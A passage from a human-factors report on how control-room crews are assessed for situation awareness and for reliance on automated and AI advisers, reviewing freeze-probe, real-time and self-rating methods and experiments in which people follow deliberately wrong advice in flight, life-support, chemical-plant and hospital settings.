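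Moens and colleagues collected the rules for freeze-probe questioning. The first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes into the run, with later ones at random, three to six minutes apart. Each should last at most two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions, and participants need three to five practice runs beforehand. The assessor should score each level of situation awareness separately, because an average can hide a crew that perceives the current situation well but fails to anticipate what happens next. Chen and colleagues departed from these rules by fixing their two freezes in advance, one after the diagnosis and one after the corrective actions.

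False indications complicate scoring. If a stuck sensor shows 80 degrees while the reactor is at 95, an operator who answers "80" has read the display correctly but is wrong about the plant. The assessor should therefore score such answers against both the display and the simulated plant. A crew that scores well against the display but badly against the plant has paid attention but been misled, so telling it to watch the screens more closely won't help.

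Moens and colleagues report that none of 11 studies of whether freezing disturbs the crew found harm to performance or workload. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had raised a different concern in 1995, that the questions themselves can change what people know. This matters when the advice is wrong, because an operator who has just been asked about the jacket water is likely to look at it when the screens come back, and may discover the error only because of the question. It helps to hide the revealing question among a dozen others and to judge the crew's response to the advice mainly from what it did before the first freeze.

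Under this method, operators also get no credit for knowing exactly where to find a reading they do not remember. The method does not measure awareness in the minutes between freezes, and it cannot be used in a working plant because the plant cannot be frozen.

The evidence that SAGAT works is stronger than for any rival measure. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies comparing conditions in which awareness ought to differ, such as two display designs. SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5% of 152 such studies, and in 94% of the 64 that applied it as intended. A version for control rooms did so in 75%, but across only four studies. However, Endsley invented the method, and Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence for its validity in their sources came from her two reviews, although these summarise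 more than 200 studies by many other people. They also pass on the criticism that she selected results by statistical significance when estimating the link between awareness and performance, which tends to inflate the link because weak correlations drop out of the average.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. Every few minutes an assessor asks whether the operator is ready for a question. When the operator agrees, the assessor asks it and records the answer and how long it took.

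Response time matters in SPAM because operators can look at their displays before answering. Asked whether the cooling-water valve is fully open, an operator who has been following it might answer in two seconds, while another might need ten to find the right display. Both answers are correct, and only the response times distinguish the operator who was keeping track. Knowing where to find information therefore improves an operator's score on SPAM but not on SAGAT. SPAM can also be used when the task cannot be stopped.

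Six of 15 studies found that SPAM's questions harmed performance or added to the workload. Operators can also put off a question until they are less busy, so the assessor tends to miss the most important minutes of a transient. A slow answer may mean only that the operator was busy, and SPAM scores do vary with workload. In Endsley's comparison, SPAM detected the expected differences in 64% of studies, well below SAGAT. It also has a drawback for testing bad advice, because a question can lead the operator to the reading that contradicts the advice while there is still time to act on it.

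### Rating oneself afterwards

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew systems, is the easiest to use. After the run, operators rate ten things from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation: how unstable, variable and complex it was. Four concern the attention they could supply, and three concern their understanding, including the quantity and quality of the information they had. With $D$, $S$ and $U$ as the totals for demand, supply and understanding, the score is

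$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

A crew that is wrong about the reactor can score more than twice as high as one that is close to the truth. Suppose the crew in the reactor example accepts that the temperature sensor has drifted. The night seems quiet to them, so they rate each demand item 2, each supply item 5 and each understanding item 6, for a score of 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. A second crew has noticed the warm jacket water and doubts the diagnosis. The situation seems unstable and complicated to them, so their demand ratings add up to 17. Their supply ratings are the same as the first crew's, but they rate each understanding item only 4, for a score of 12 − (17 − 20) = 15.

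I have made these ratings up for illustration, but the research points the same way.

Moens and colleagues report that SART scores had no significant correlation with answers to direct questions in most of the studies that compared them. The scores did vary with workload and confidence. In one study that recorded both operators' accuracy and their confidence, SART scores rose with confidence and fell as accuracy increased. The outcome also influences ratings given after the event, since people who succeeded tend to remember having understood the situation.

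When direct questions and operators' self-reports disagree, the questions are the better guide to what the crew knew. Operators cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of, and convincing wrong advice creates such gaps. A low score on the questions still deserves a check, because some questions may cover readings that an experienced operator would rightly ignore. If experienced operators agree that the questions matter, the low score can be accepted.

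The self-rating is still worth collecting as a measure of confidence. A crew that answers wrongly but feels certain should worry the assessor most, because it has no reason to look again or call someone, whereas an unsure crew probably would.

### Eye movements and control logs

Answering questions takes time and attention, so researchers have looked for signs of awareness they can record without asking. The outcome of a run is a poor sign of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

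Eye trackers show where an operator looked and for how long. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological measurements of situation awareness*, compared eye measures with direct measures of awareness. Measures of deliberate looking, such as time spent on a display, tended to correlate with awareness, while blinking and pupil size did not. But only four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation. An eye tracker can establish that nobody looked at the jacket-water temperature after the advice appeared, but if somebody did look, it can't show how they interpreted the reading.

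Control systems already log which displays operators open, which alarms they acknowledge and which settings they change, so using these logs requires no extra equipment. But the logs can be ambiguous, since an operator who opens six displays may be lost or may be checking the advice thoroughly.

The most detailed public example comes from the formaldehyde simulator. In *Experiment data*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) released recordings of 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, who each worked through three faults with different kinds of support. *Managing the unexpected* used data from 87 of the participants to test whether the logs could predict which runs would end in error, such as a tank shutdown or an overheated reactor. The better of its two models was a Bayesian network, which represents how strongly each quantity depends on the others. The researchers trained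 it on part of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits.

The model was right 89.5% of the time. In an average test set of 82 runs, 23 ended in error, and the model identified about 18 of them and raised three or four false alarms. Always predicting "no error" would be right 72% of the time. The third scenario had a flood of alarms and was so hard that most participants failed it. Judging by the success rates the model gives for each scenario, predicting failure in every run of the third and success in all the others would be right about 82% of the time. The logs therefore add perhaps seven or eight percentage points of accuracy over knowing only the scenario, and in a real plant the model would not be told the scenario.

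Some of the remaining accuracy comes from measures that partly reflect the outcome. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms over the whole run, but failing to control the plant sets off more alarms. In the third scenario, the "response time" is how long the participant kept the reactor from overheating, which is close to the outcome itself. A model that needs such figures can detect a failure but cannot give much warning of one. Each participant also contributed three runs, and the random splits apparently did not keep them together, so the same person's runs may be in both the training and test data.

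The researchers then added questionnaires to a simpler statistical model, which included SART as a predictor of error but not SPAM. The comparison is a poor test of the two methods as their inventors designed them, so it is only weak evidence against direct questions. Participants filled in SART after the run, when many would have known that they had failed. According to Amazu and colleagues, the SPAM results were ratings from 1 to 5 instead of the usual answer times, and the group with the AI adviser got its questions after particular actions, while the others got theirs at about minutes 6, 8 and 12.

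Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, predicted whether runs succeeded with 95.8% accuracy, using data from 47 participants on the same kind of plant. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers from the logs how the operator and plant move between unseen states. The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of runs succeeded. If 90% had, always predicting success would have been 90% accurate.

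Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an operator's answers to the SART awareness questionnaire from ratings of 11 working conditions, including training, stress and the quality of procedures. Its average error for overall awareness was 13.8%. They conclude that the network can replace the questionnaire. That may be true, but SART largely measures confidence, so the network largely predicts confidence. They also warn that the network may have overfitted the small data set.

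A second model uses skin conductance and pupil size to track stress and attention, and from these it estimates awareness over time. Its estimates fell from 0.778 to 0.762 during the accident and came within about 2% of the SAGAT scores at four moments. But the SAGAT scores also barely changed, and a constant guess of 0.77 would have been slightly closer on average. The study describes only two freezes, so the source of the other two SAGAT scores is unclear. An assessor could use models like these to choose which recordings to review, but not yet to decide whether a crew understands its plant. Neither the Bayesian network for the formaldehyde plant nor Chen's neural network has an input for whether the advice was right.

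### The two rates of reliance

How well a crew understands the plant does not determine whether it follows the adviser, so reliance needs its own measure. The formaldehyde simulator logged the text of each recommendation and whether the operator adopted it, and participants rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 5. Neither adoption nor trust is enough by itself to measure reliance, which consists of two rates. The share of right recommendations that the crew follows should be high, and the share of wrong ones that it follows should be low.

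If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $r$ the rate of following right advice and $w$ the rate of following wrong advice, the share of decisions the crew gets right is

$$C = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w)$$

The formula counts every override of right advice as an error and every override of wrong advice as a success. This slightly overstates the crew's performance, because an operator can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

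In a hypothetical case, an AI adviser gives a crew 100 recommendations, 90 of which are right. The crew follows 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Without the adviser, the crew would decide correctly 80% of the time, both in the cases where the advice is right and in those where it is wrong.

| Correct decisions | 90 with right advice | 10 with wrong advice | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
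| With the adviser | 85.5 | 4 | 89.5 |
| Unaided | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The adviser clearly improves the crew's performance overall, but on the ten occasions when it is wrong, the crew does half as well as it would have done alone.

A single score doesn't show how often a crew follows wrong advice. The crew follows 85.5 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones out of 100, or 91.5% overall. The closeness of that rate to the adviser's 90% accuracy doesn't establish that the crew's trust is well calibrated. With the same 91.5% rate, a crew that followed all 90 right recommendations and only 1.5 wrong ones would be correct 98.5 times, while a crew that followed 81.5 right recommendations and all 10 wrong ones would be correct only 81.5 times. Any of these three crews could give a trust rating of 4 out of 5.

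The total also gives every error the same weight. Here the adviser prevents 13.5 errors and causes 4. If an error caused by wrong advice does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the plant is worse off with the adviser, even though the crew makes fewer errors.

That is quite possible if wrong advice clusters in rare transients. Clustering is likely when the software learned mainly from normal operation, when the fault causing the transient also corrupts a sensor the adviser uses, when several faults occur together but the training covered them only one at a time, or when someone tampering with the advice chooses the moment. Random programming errors and outdated documents would spread wrong advice more evenly.

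Suppose that 12 of the 100 recommendations come during transients and that 8 of those 12 are wrong. With the same two rates, the crew gets 82.5 of the 88 ordinary decisions right, or 94%, but only 7 of the 12 in transients, or 58%. The total is still 89.5. Unaided, the crew would get 9.6 of those 12 right if its 80% accuracy held under pressure. Lower unaided accuracy would narrow the gap, but a crew short of time may also check less and follow more than 60% of the wrong advice. An assessor should therefore calculate both rates separately for steady operation and for transients.

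The numbers are harder to collect than to define. A log can show that the operator did what the adviser recommended, but not whether the operator would have done it anyway. In some simulator runs, the assessor can ask for the operator's own decision before showing the advice, or the assessor can compare crews with and without the adviser. At a working plant, somebody has to review each recommendation afterwards and decide whether it was right.

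The rate at which crews follow wrong advice is also harder to estimate than the rate for correct advice, because a good adviser is rarely wrong. If a crew follows 6 of 10 wrong recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Collecting more cases during plant operation would take years, so assessors have to insert wrong advice into simulator sessions often enough to estimate the rate.

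## Testing whether operators catch wrong advice

It is easy to give a crew wrong advice in a simulator, but a poorly designed session can give misleading results. A crew may seem gullible because the fault was difficult, or alert because it expected a trick.

To test whether crews at the reactor with the clogged strainer would accept the diagnosis of a drifted sensor, an assessor should first have them work through several faults that the adviser diagnoses correctly, because operators in a real plant will usually have had months of good advice before they meet a bad diagnosis. The assessor should tell them that the adviser can be wrong, but not when. The displays must show the evidence against the diagnosis. If the plant has no reading of the jacket-water temperature, holding the feed may be reasonable given the information available, and the assessor should not count it as a commission error.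 Some crews must also face the same fault without an adviser. If 40% of both the aided and unaided crews blame the sensor, the fault is hard and the adviser has done no measurable harm.

Giving a crew a larger share of wrong diagnoses yields more data but makes the test less like a working plant, and a crew that gets many in an afternoon stops trusting the adviser. With only one wrong diagnosis, the test shows only whether the crew caught that error. One experiment below gave a single wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, while another put errors into three of six cases.

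Most of the experiments with simulated flights and plants used conventional aids whose mistakes the researchers had scripted. The evidence on wrong advice from machine-learning models comes mainly from medicine.

### Simulated flights

Skitka's experiment with 80 students, described earlier, met most of these conditions. The aided students followed about four of the six wrong instructions on average, but they varied widely. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

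Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued bad instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka's text describes this last result as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but the labels in her table don't support that. We can't tell from a correlation whether suspicion prevented errors or whether students who caught a bad instruction then remembered the aid as less reliable.

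Her next experiment tested three remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training. Students learned in the ordinary training that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, in the second that they must, and in the third what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

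Neither a second crew member nor the prompt made a measurable difference. With ordinary training, students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who had learned about the two kinds of error did clearly better but still followed 2.59, or 43%. Ordering students to verify did not significantly reduce commission errors, and no kind of training reduced omission errors.

The result for pairs is discouraging for plants that rely on a second operator as a check. But Skitka's second student was also working through 75 multiplication problems and looking at the same screen, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a reviewer who has time and a separate source of information.

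Professional pilots also made these errors. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that contained opportunities for both kinds of error, including a false message that an engine was on fire. When the pilots later described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Pilots who flew in crews also had false memories of this kind about the engine fire.

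Because of that finding, an assessor needs a log or recording to compare with what operators say in a debriefing. Operators who accepted the drifted-sensor diagnosis may sincerely report that the jacket water looked cool, so an interview will tend to overstate how much they checked.

The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of which group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable, so this is weak support for trying to instil the feeling.

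According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the experienced pilots in this study were more susceptible to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

### A diagnostic aid that fails once

An experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, comes closest to the fair test described above. Participants supervised a simulated space-capsule life-support system that normally ran by itself. When something such as a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on. The participant had to find the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

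Tank levels, flows and trend graphs stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. This let the program record which readings each person opened before deciding. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis.

The 56 participants, all engineering students, trained in one session of four and a half hours and did the experiment in another. One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For one group it gave only the diagnosis, for another it also listed the actions to take, and for the last it carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses.

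The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row. On these faults, the aided groups got almost every diagnosis right, compared with about 91% for the unaided group, and they were faster. On the nineteenth fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis that the readings plainly contradicted, and 18 of the 42 participants with an aid followed it. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly.

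The comparison shows that the fault was not hard to diagnose and that the aid caused most of the errors. The share of people who would follow the wrong diagnosis is much less certain. With 42 participants and one wrong diagnosis each, it could plausibly be from about 29% to 58%, and another fault might give a different figure. The measure also counts only the first repair order. In the simulation, the warning stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants had a chance to recover, as a reactor crew might when the temperature keeps climbing.

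The most useful result is that 11 of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 7 had skipped a necessary reading.

The time participants spent on each reading suggests why some missed the mistake. Those who caught it slowed down when the readings conflicted with the aid's advice. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues argue that these participants kept up the routine of checking without really taking in what they saw. They consider it less likely that the participants noticed the conflict and decided to trust the aid, but acknowledge that this experiment could not settle the question.

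Another experiment, with 88 engineering students, therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The participants had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to one another. Those who had opened the readings but couldn't report them had looked at them without taking them in, while those who could report the contradiction but had still followed the aid had discounted it. The results suggest that commission errors can arise in both ways, as well as from incomplete checking.

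An assessor can apply the same method to the clogged strainer. If the crew never opened the display with the jacket-water temperature, moving the reading next to the advice might help. If they opened it but can't say what it showed, moving it will probably do little. If they know the water was warm and still believe the sensor has drifted, they may not understand how the cooling works. The last two cases look the same in a log that shows only that the crew opened the display.

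### Meeting failures in training

Participants were warned that the aid could fail, but 43% still followed it. Letting participants experience a failure seems to work better than warning them, but the benefit is narrow.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments on similar simulations. In one (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some participants experienced rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it. Across the two experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checking. Those who had checked every necessary reading seldom made the error, unlike in the later result, where 11 of 18 had checked everything.

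In the other experiment, 75% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some of their 24 participants practice in which the automation missed faults, and told the others only that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

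The participants apparently learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the whole system could. Lee and See's idea of specific trust predicts this, since people can lose trust in one function and keep it in another. A plant that trains its crews on missed alarms therefore has little reason to expect them to resist wrong diagnoses better. The experiment had only 24 participants, though, so it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

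The timing of a failure matters too. The experiment with 88 students had four groups. Two groups met the critical wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and two after 20. In each pair, one group had also met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Wrong diagnoses had a stronger effect than correct ones. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reaches the same conclusion, but it appears to be a shorter account of the same experiment, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

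Each of these experiments took place within a few days, so they don't show how long one bad diagnosis keeps an operator cautious when the next several hundred are right, as they would be in a plant with a good adviser. A refresher might be necessary, but how often to give it would be a guess.

Skitka's result on training is partly consistent with this, because explaining the errors to students reduced commission errors, while ordering them to verify did not. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes from the experimental literature that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some kinds of training still seem to lower the error rate, but in these experiments none brought it close to the rate of people working without an aid.

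### What the formaldehyde trials can show

Mietkiewicz and colleagues developed the partly machine-learned adviser for the simulated formaldehyde plant. To test it, they had 48 people supervise the plant as conditions changed, 25 with the adviser and 23 without it. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and none were working control room operators.

The group without the adviser had on-screen procedures, so the trial compared the adviser with a fairly good alternative. The researchers timed how long participants took to make the first correct move, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and to act correctly, such as setting the valve to the right value.

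| Average time in seconds | First move, no adviser | First move, adviser | Correct action, no adviser | Correct action, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: nitrogen control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Scenario 2: nitrogen source fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Scenario 3: heat recovery fault | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The adviser clearly sped up the first move in the first two scenarios. In scenario 1, the group with the adviser made its first move 169 seconds sooner than the group without it, but set the right value only 80 seconds sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither difference in scenario 3 was significant. The times also varied widely. In scenario 1, the standard deviation of the first-move time with the adviser was 131 seconds, more than the average. Since no time can be below zero, most participants must have been quick and a few very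 slow.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, give some likely reasons for the slow ones, based on what they saw during the wider experiment, in which the 92 participants worked with four different kinds of support. Several people with the adviser did not notice its suggestions at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the adviser only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both at once, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. These participants were ignoring good advice, so the group averages understate how much the adviser could help someone who used it and don't show how many people didn't use it.

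The two measures of situation awareness gave different results. The group with the adviser scored significantly lower on SPAM, a set of questions asked during the task, for both monitoring and intervention. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items in SART, the self-rating completed afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants with the adviser relied on it too much, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood more.

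That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The two groups got their SPAM questions at different moments, so the lower scores could reflect when the researchers asked, or how little time people had spent on a fault they had already dealt with. I would treat the lower scores as a reason to run a better test.

The evidence that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload is weaker than Mietkiewicz and colleagues' abstract suggests. Participants rated six kinds of load on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and only frustration was lower with the adviser. Mental demand, time pressure, effort and the overall score did not differ significantly. Comparing six unrelated ratings gives about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck.

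The researchers also point to a lower heart rate in the group with the adviser, but this finding comes from smartwatch data on 31 people. The difference was borderline significant in one statistical test and not significant in another, and the analysis did not adjust for people's different resting heart rates. The trial therefore supports the claim that the adviser made the task less frustrating, but not that it gave participants less to think about.

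The most serious limitation for this question is that the researchers never gave participants deliberately wrong advice. Some of the advice was mistaken. In scenario 2, the adviser first identifies the control valve as the cause, then corrects itself after ten seconds. In scenario 3, its first recommendation does not solve the problem, and it then tells the operator to call the supervisor. But the researchers did not analyse these moments separately, and the adviser corrected itself both times, so participants did not have to catch the errors.

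The trial therefore estimates how much good advice speeds people up, but not how often they would follow bad advice. Someone who checks the advice quickly and someone who accepts it without checking can both make the first move in a minute. If the flow meter had stuck at a low value, the second person would have added nitrogen just as quickly to a tank that didn't need it. The trial also cannot show whether the lower SPAM scores matter, because poorer awareness would have affected performance only if participants had needed to notice something without the adviser's help.

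The simulator could support a proper test with few changes. It already logs each recommendation and whether the participant adopted it, and has groups with and without the adviser. It would need a scenario with a stuck flow meter, a correct pressure display to expose the mistake, and a run of good advice beforehand.

### Wrong machine-learned advice in hospitals

Researchers have tested wrong advice from machine-learning systems more thoroughly in hospitals than in control rooms. Clinicians are trained differently from operators and usually have more time to think, so the direction of the results is more likely to carry over to control rooms than the exact figures.

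Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Some also came with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, some with AI notes that pointed out relevant data, some with both, and some with neither.

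Participants did better if they worried more about patients who were heading for an emergency and less about the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own article on the study, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than they did unaided, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

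Performance can get more than 100% worse because it is measured by how much higher participants rate emergencies than other patients. Suppose that, unaided, participants give an average rating of 7 to the emergencies and 4 to the other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% deterioration closes it, so the ratings no longer separate the two groups. A 110% deterioration makes the gap −0.3, which means participants are slightly more worried about the patients who are fine. In the study, some wrong predictions did lead participants to mistake emergencies for routine cases and the reverse.

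These were often cases that participants judged easily on their own. The algorithm and the nurses were good at different cases, so in theory they should have made up for each other's errors, but the nurses followed the prediction even where their own judgement was better. The notes on relevant data didn't help people to recognise a bad prediction, although they sometimes pointed to data that did not support it. This suggests that showing evidence is not enough to make an adviser safe.

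This study tests reliance better than the formaldehyde trial because it includes an unaided comparison and predictions that range from good to bad. Its weaknesses are that nearly all the participants were students, that they rated historical cases rather than treating patients, and that the published figures describe the most misleading predictions, not typical ones. The researchers also use the study to promote their own method of testing people and AI together. I think they are right that averaging over good and bad advice would have hidden the problem.

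*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews similar experiments with physicians. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Part of that fall reflects the loss of good help, since the figures don't include ratings made without suggestions. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment tested belief in AI advice more than it tested any AI system.

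Experience helped these radiologists but not the pilots who missed events when the automation was silent. One possible reason is that people can use expertise to judge a suggestion, but have nothing to judge when none arrives. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The equivalent in a plant would be a diagnostic system that shows "no anomaly" while a fault develops.

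The review includes one randomised test of this kind with a language model. Researchers gave 44 physicians the model's suggestions for six written cases. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The training did not remove the harm, and we can't tell whether it reduced it because there was no untrained group.

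The formaldehyde trials and a trial with 50 physicians suggest that people can also miss much of the benefit of accurate advice. In the physician trial, those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult cases, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. A test that contains only wrong advice would miss this problem, because a crew that has learned to distrust its adviser will do well on it.

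The review also found that the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. An assessor might therefore compare how often crews accept a wrong recommendation from the software and how often they accept the same recommendation from a shift supervisor. If crews accept both equally often, part of the problem is how they handle advice in general.

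### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A plant can have its advisory system only name the fault, also recommend a response, or also carry out that response once the operator agrees. Researchers call how much the system does its degree of automation. The degree rises when software takes over more of the steps from gathering information to acting on it, or does more within a step. Researchers disagree over whether a higher degree makes people less aware of the process and worse at coping when the automation fails.

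The "lumberjack" view is that the more a system automates, the worse operators do when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The main support for this view is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. In the pooled results, more automation was associated with better performance while everything worked, and with lower situation awareness and worse performance once the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. An advisory system makes that move when it goes from reporting "the sensor has drifted" to advising "keep the feed steady".

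Jamieson and Skraaning objected that this evidence came largely from simplified tasks, often with students. They tested the prediction with licensed nuclear crews in a realistic control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-offs. Licensed operators have years of training in the process, and they work in teams with procedures and alarms that do not depend on the automation. These supports, few of which students in laboratory studies have, may help a crew perform well when one tool fails.

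Supporters of the model replied that the null result did not justify that conclusion, because the experiment had too little statistical power (too small a chance of detecting a real effect) and its measures did not provide a proper test.

In the life-support experiment, the wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 people whose aid only diagnosed, 7 of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions, and 5 of the 14 whose aid also carried them out. These differences are not significant and do not follow the order that the lumberjack model predicts. If the true shares in the last two groups were 50% and 36%, an experiment would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Licensed crews are scarce and their simulator time is expensive, so experiments with them will usually be far too small to detect a difference of that size.

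Even a small experiment with crews can reveal a very large effect, so a null result is some evidence against one. If an effect is too small to detect with any feasible number of crews, its supporters also cannot claim that anyone has shown it in real control rooms.

The point about measurement is also fair, because the formaldehyde trial would support the lumberjack view if judged by SPAM and count against it if judged by SART, even though the same people did the same tasks.

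Other experiments do not settle the dispute. In the life-support simulation, people whose aid carried out the actions diagnosed faults fastest, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other aided groups. They were also the most likely to skip the test actions needed to confirm a complicated diagnosis. In the last block, without the aid, the other two aided groups controlled the faulty system by hand better than they had before using an aid, but this group did slightly worse. The lumberjack effect therefore appeared in this group's manual control, which the aid had taken over, but not in its ability to diagnose faults.

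Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions hurt their performance more. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the life-support simulation, participants with the most automated aid spent more time checking and coped better after it failed. But that aid gave them a fixed interval in which to veto each action, so they may have checked more because they had nothing else to do while they waited.

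Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation on a simulated steam generator in a newer nuclear experiment, *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. Performance was best with high automation and with a version in which the person agrees to each operation. They report no automation failures in their summary of the results, so the experiment adds little on whether operators catch wrong advice. It supports the undisputed part of the lumberjack model, that automation helps while it works.

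I lean towards taking the lumberjack effect seriously for advisory systems, mainly because experiments with both pilots and students show that recommending the wrong action can do harm. The claim that awareness always falls as automation rises has much weaker support. A plant with six crews cannot settle either question in its own simulator, but it can find out which wrong diagnoses its operators accept, and whether they accept them more often when the screen also shows a recommended action.

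## Working out how much time operators have during a transient

Operators who accept a wrong diagnosis can often still correct it, as participants in the life-support simulation could when the warning stayed red after a wrong repair. Whether they do so in time depends on how fast the plant is moving towards danger. They may have hours in steady operation but minutes in a transient, and the conditions that shorten the time also make the mistake harder to see.

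All the evidence in this section concerns conventional displays and automation. The data on how long crews take come from nuclear control rooms, and the three accidents happened between 1979 and 2009. Only one of them, the loss of Air France flight 447, involved an advisory system.

### Why transients are the hard case

In steady operation, a reading from five minutes ago is still roughly right, so an operator has time to compare instruments. In a transient, the readings change during the comparison, and some change faster than others. For example, a large vessel warms slowly, so its temperature may look normal for some time after it loses cooling. Different faults can also look alike at first, as the failed nitrogen source and the failed control valve did in the formaldehyde plant.

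One fault can set off many alarms. When a reactor loses cooling, its temperature crosses a limit, then its pressure, then perhaps a level in downstream equipment, and each crossing triggers a separate alarm. The alarm standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, or less than a minute per alarm on average, as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage.

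The alarm flood at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, was far worse. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. When the accident began, more than 100 went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, an operator, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded the alarms ran hours behind and jammed at one point, so the crew lost much of the record of which alarm came first, which is often the best clue to what has failed.

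A crew can also act on a wrong picture of the plant without discovering the error. Suppose the crew of the reactor with the clogged strainer believes that the temperature sensor has drifted, and holds the feed steady. The reading keeps climbing, as it would if the sensor were still drifting. If a technician then adjusts the sensor to read lower, the display returns to normal, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. But the controller uses the same sensor, so it cuts the cooling water and the reactor gets hotter.

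### The time budget

Human reliability analysis methods estimate the probability that people will fail at a required task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published one, IDHEAS-ECA, in 2022. Part of it compares the time operators have with the time they need.

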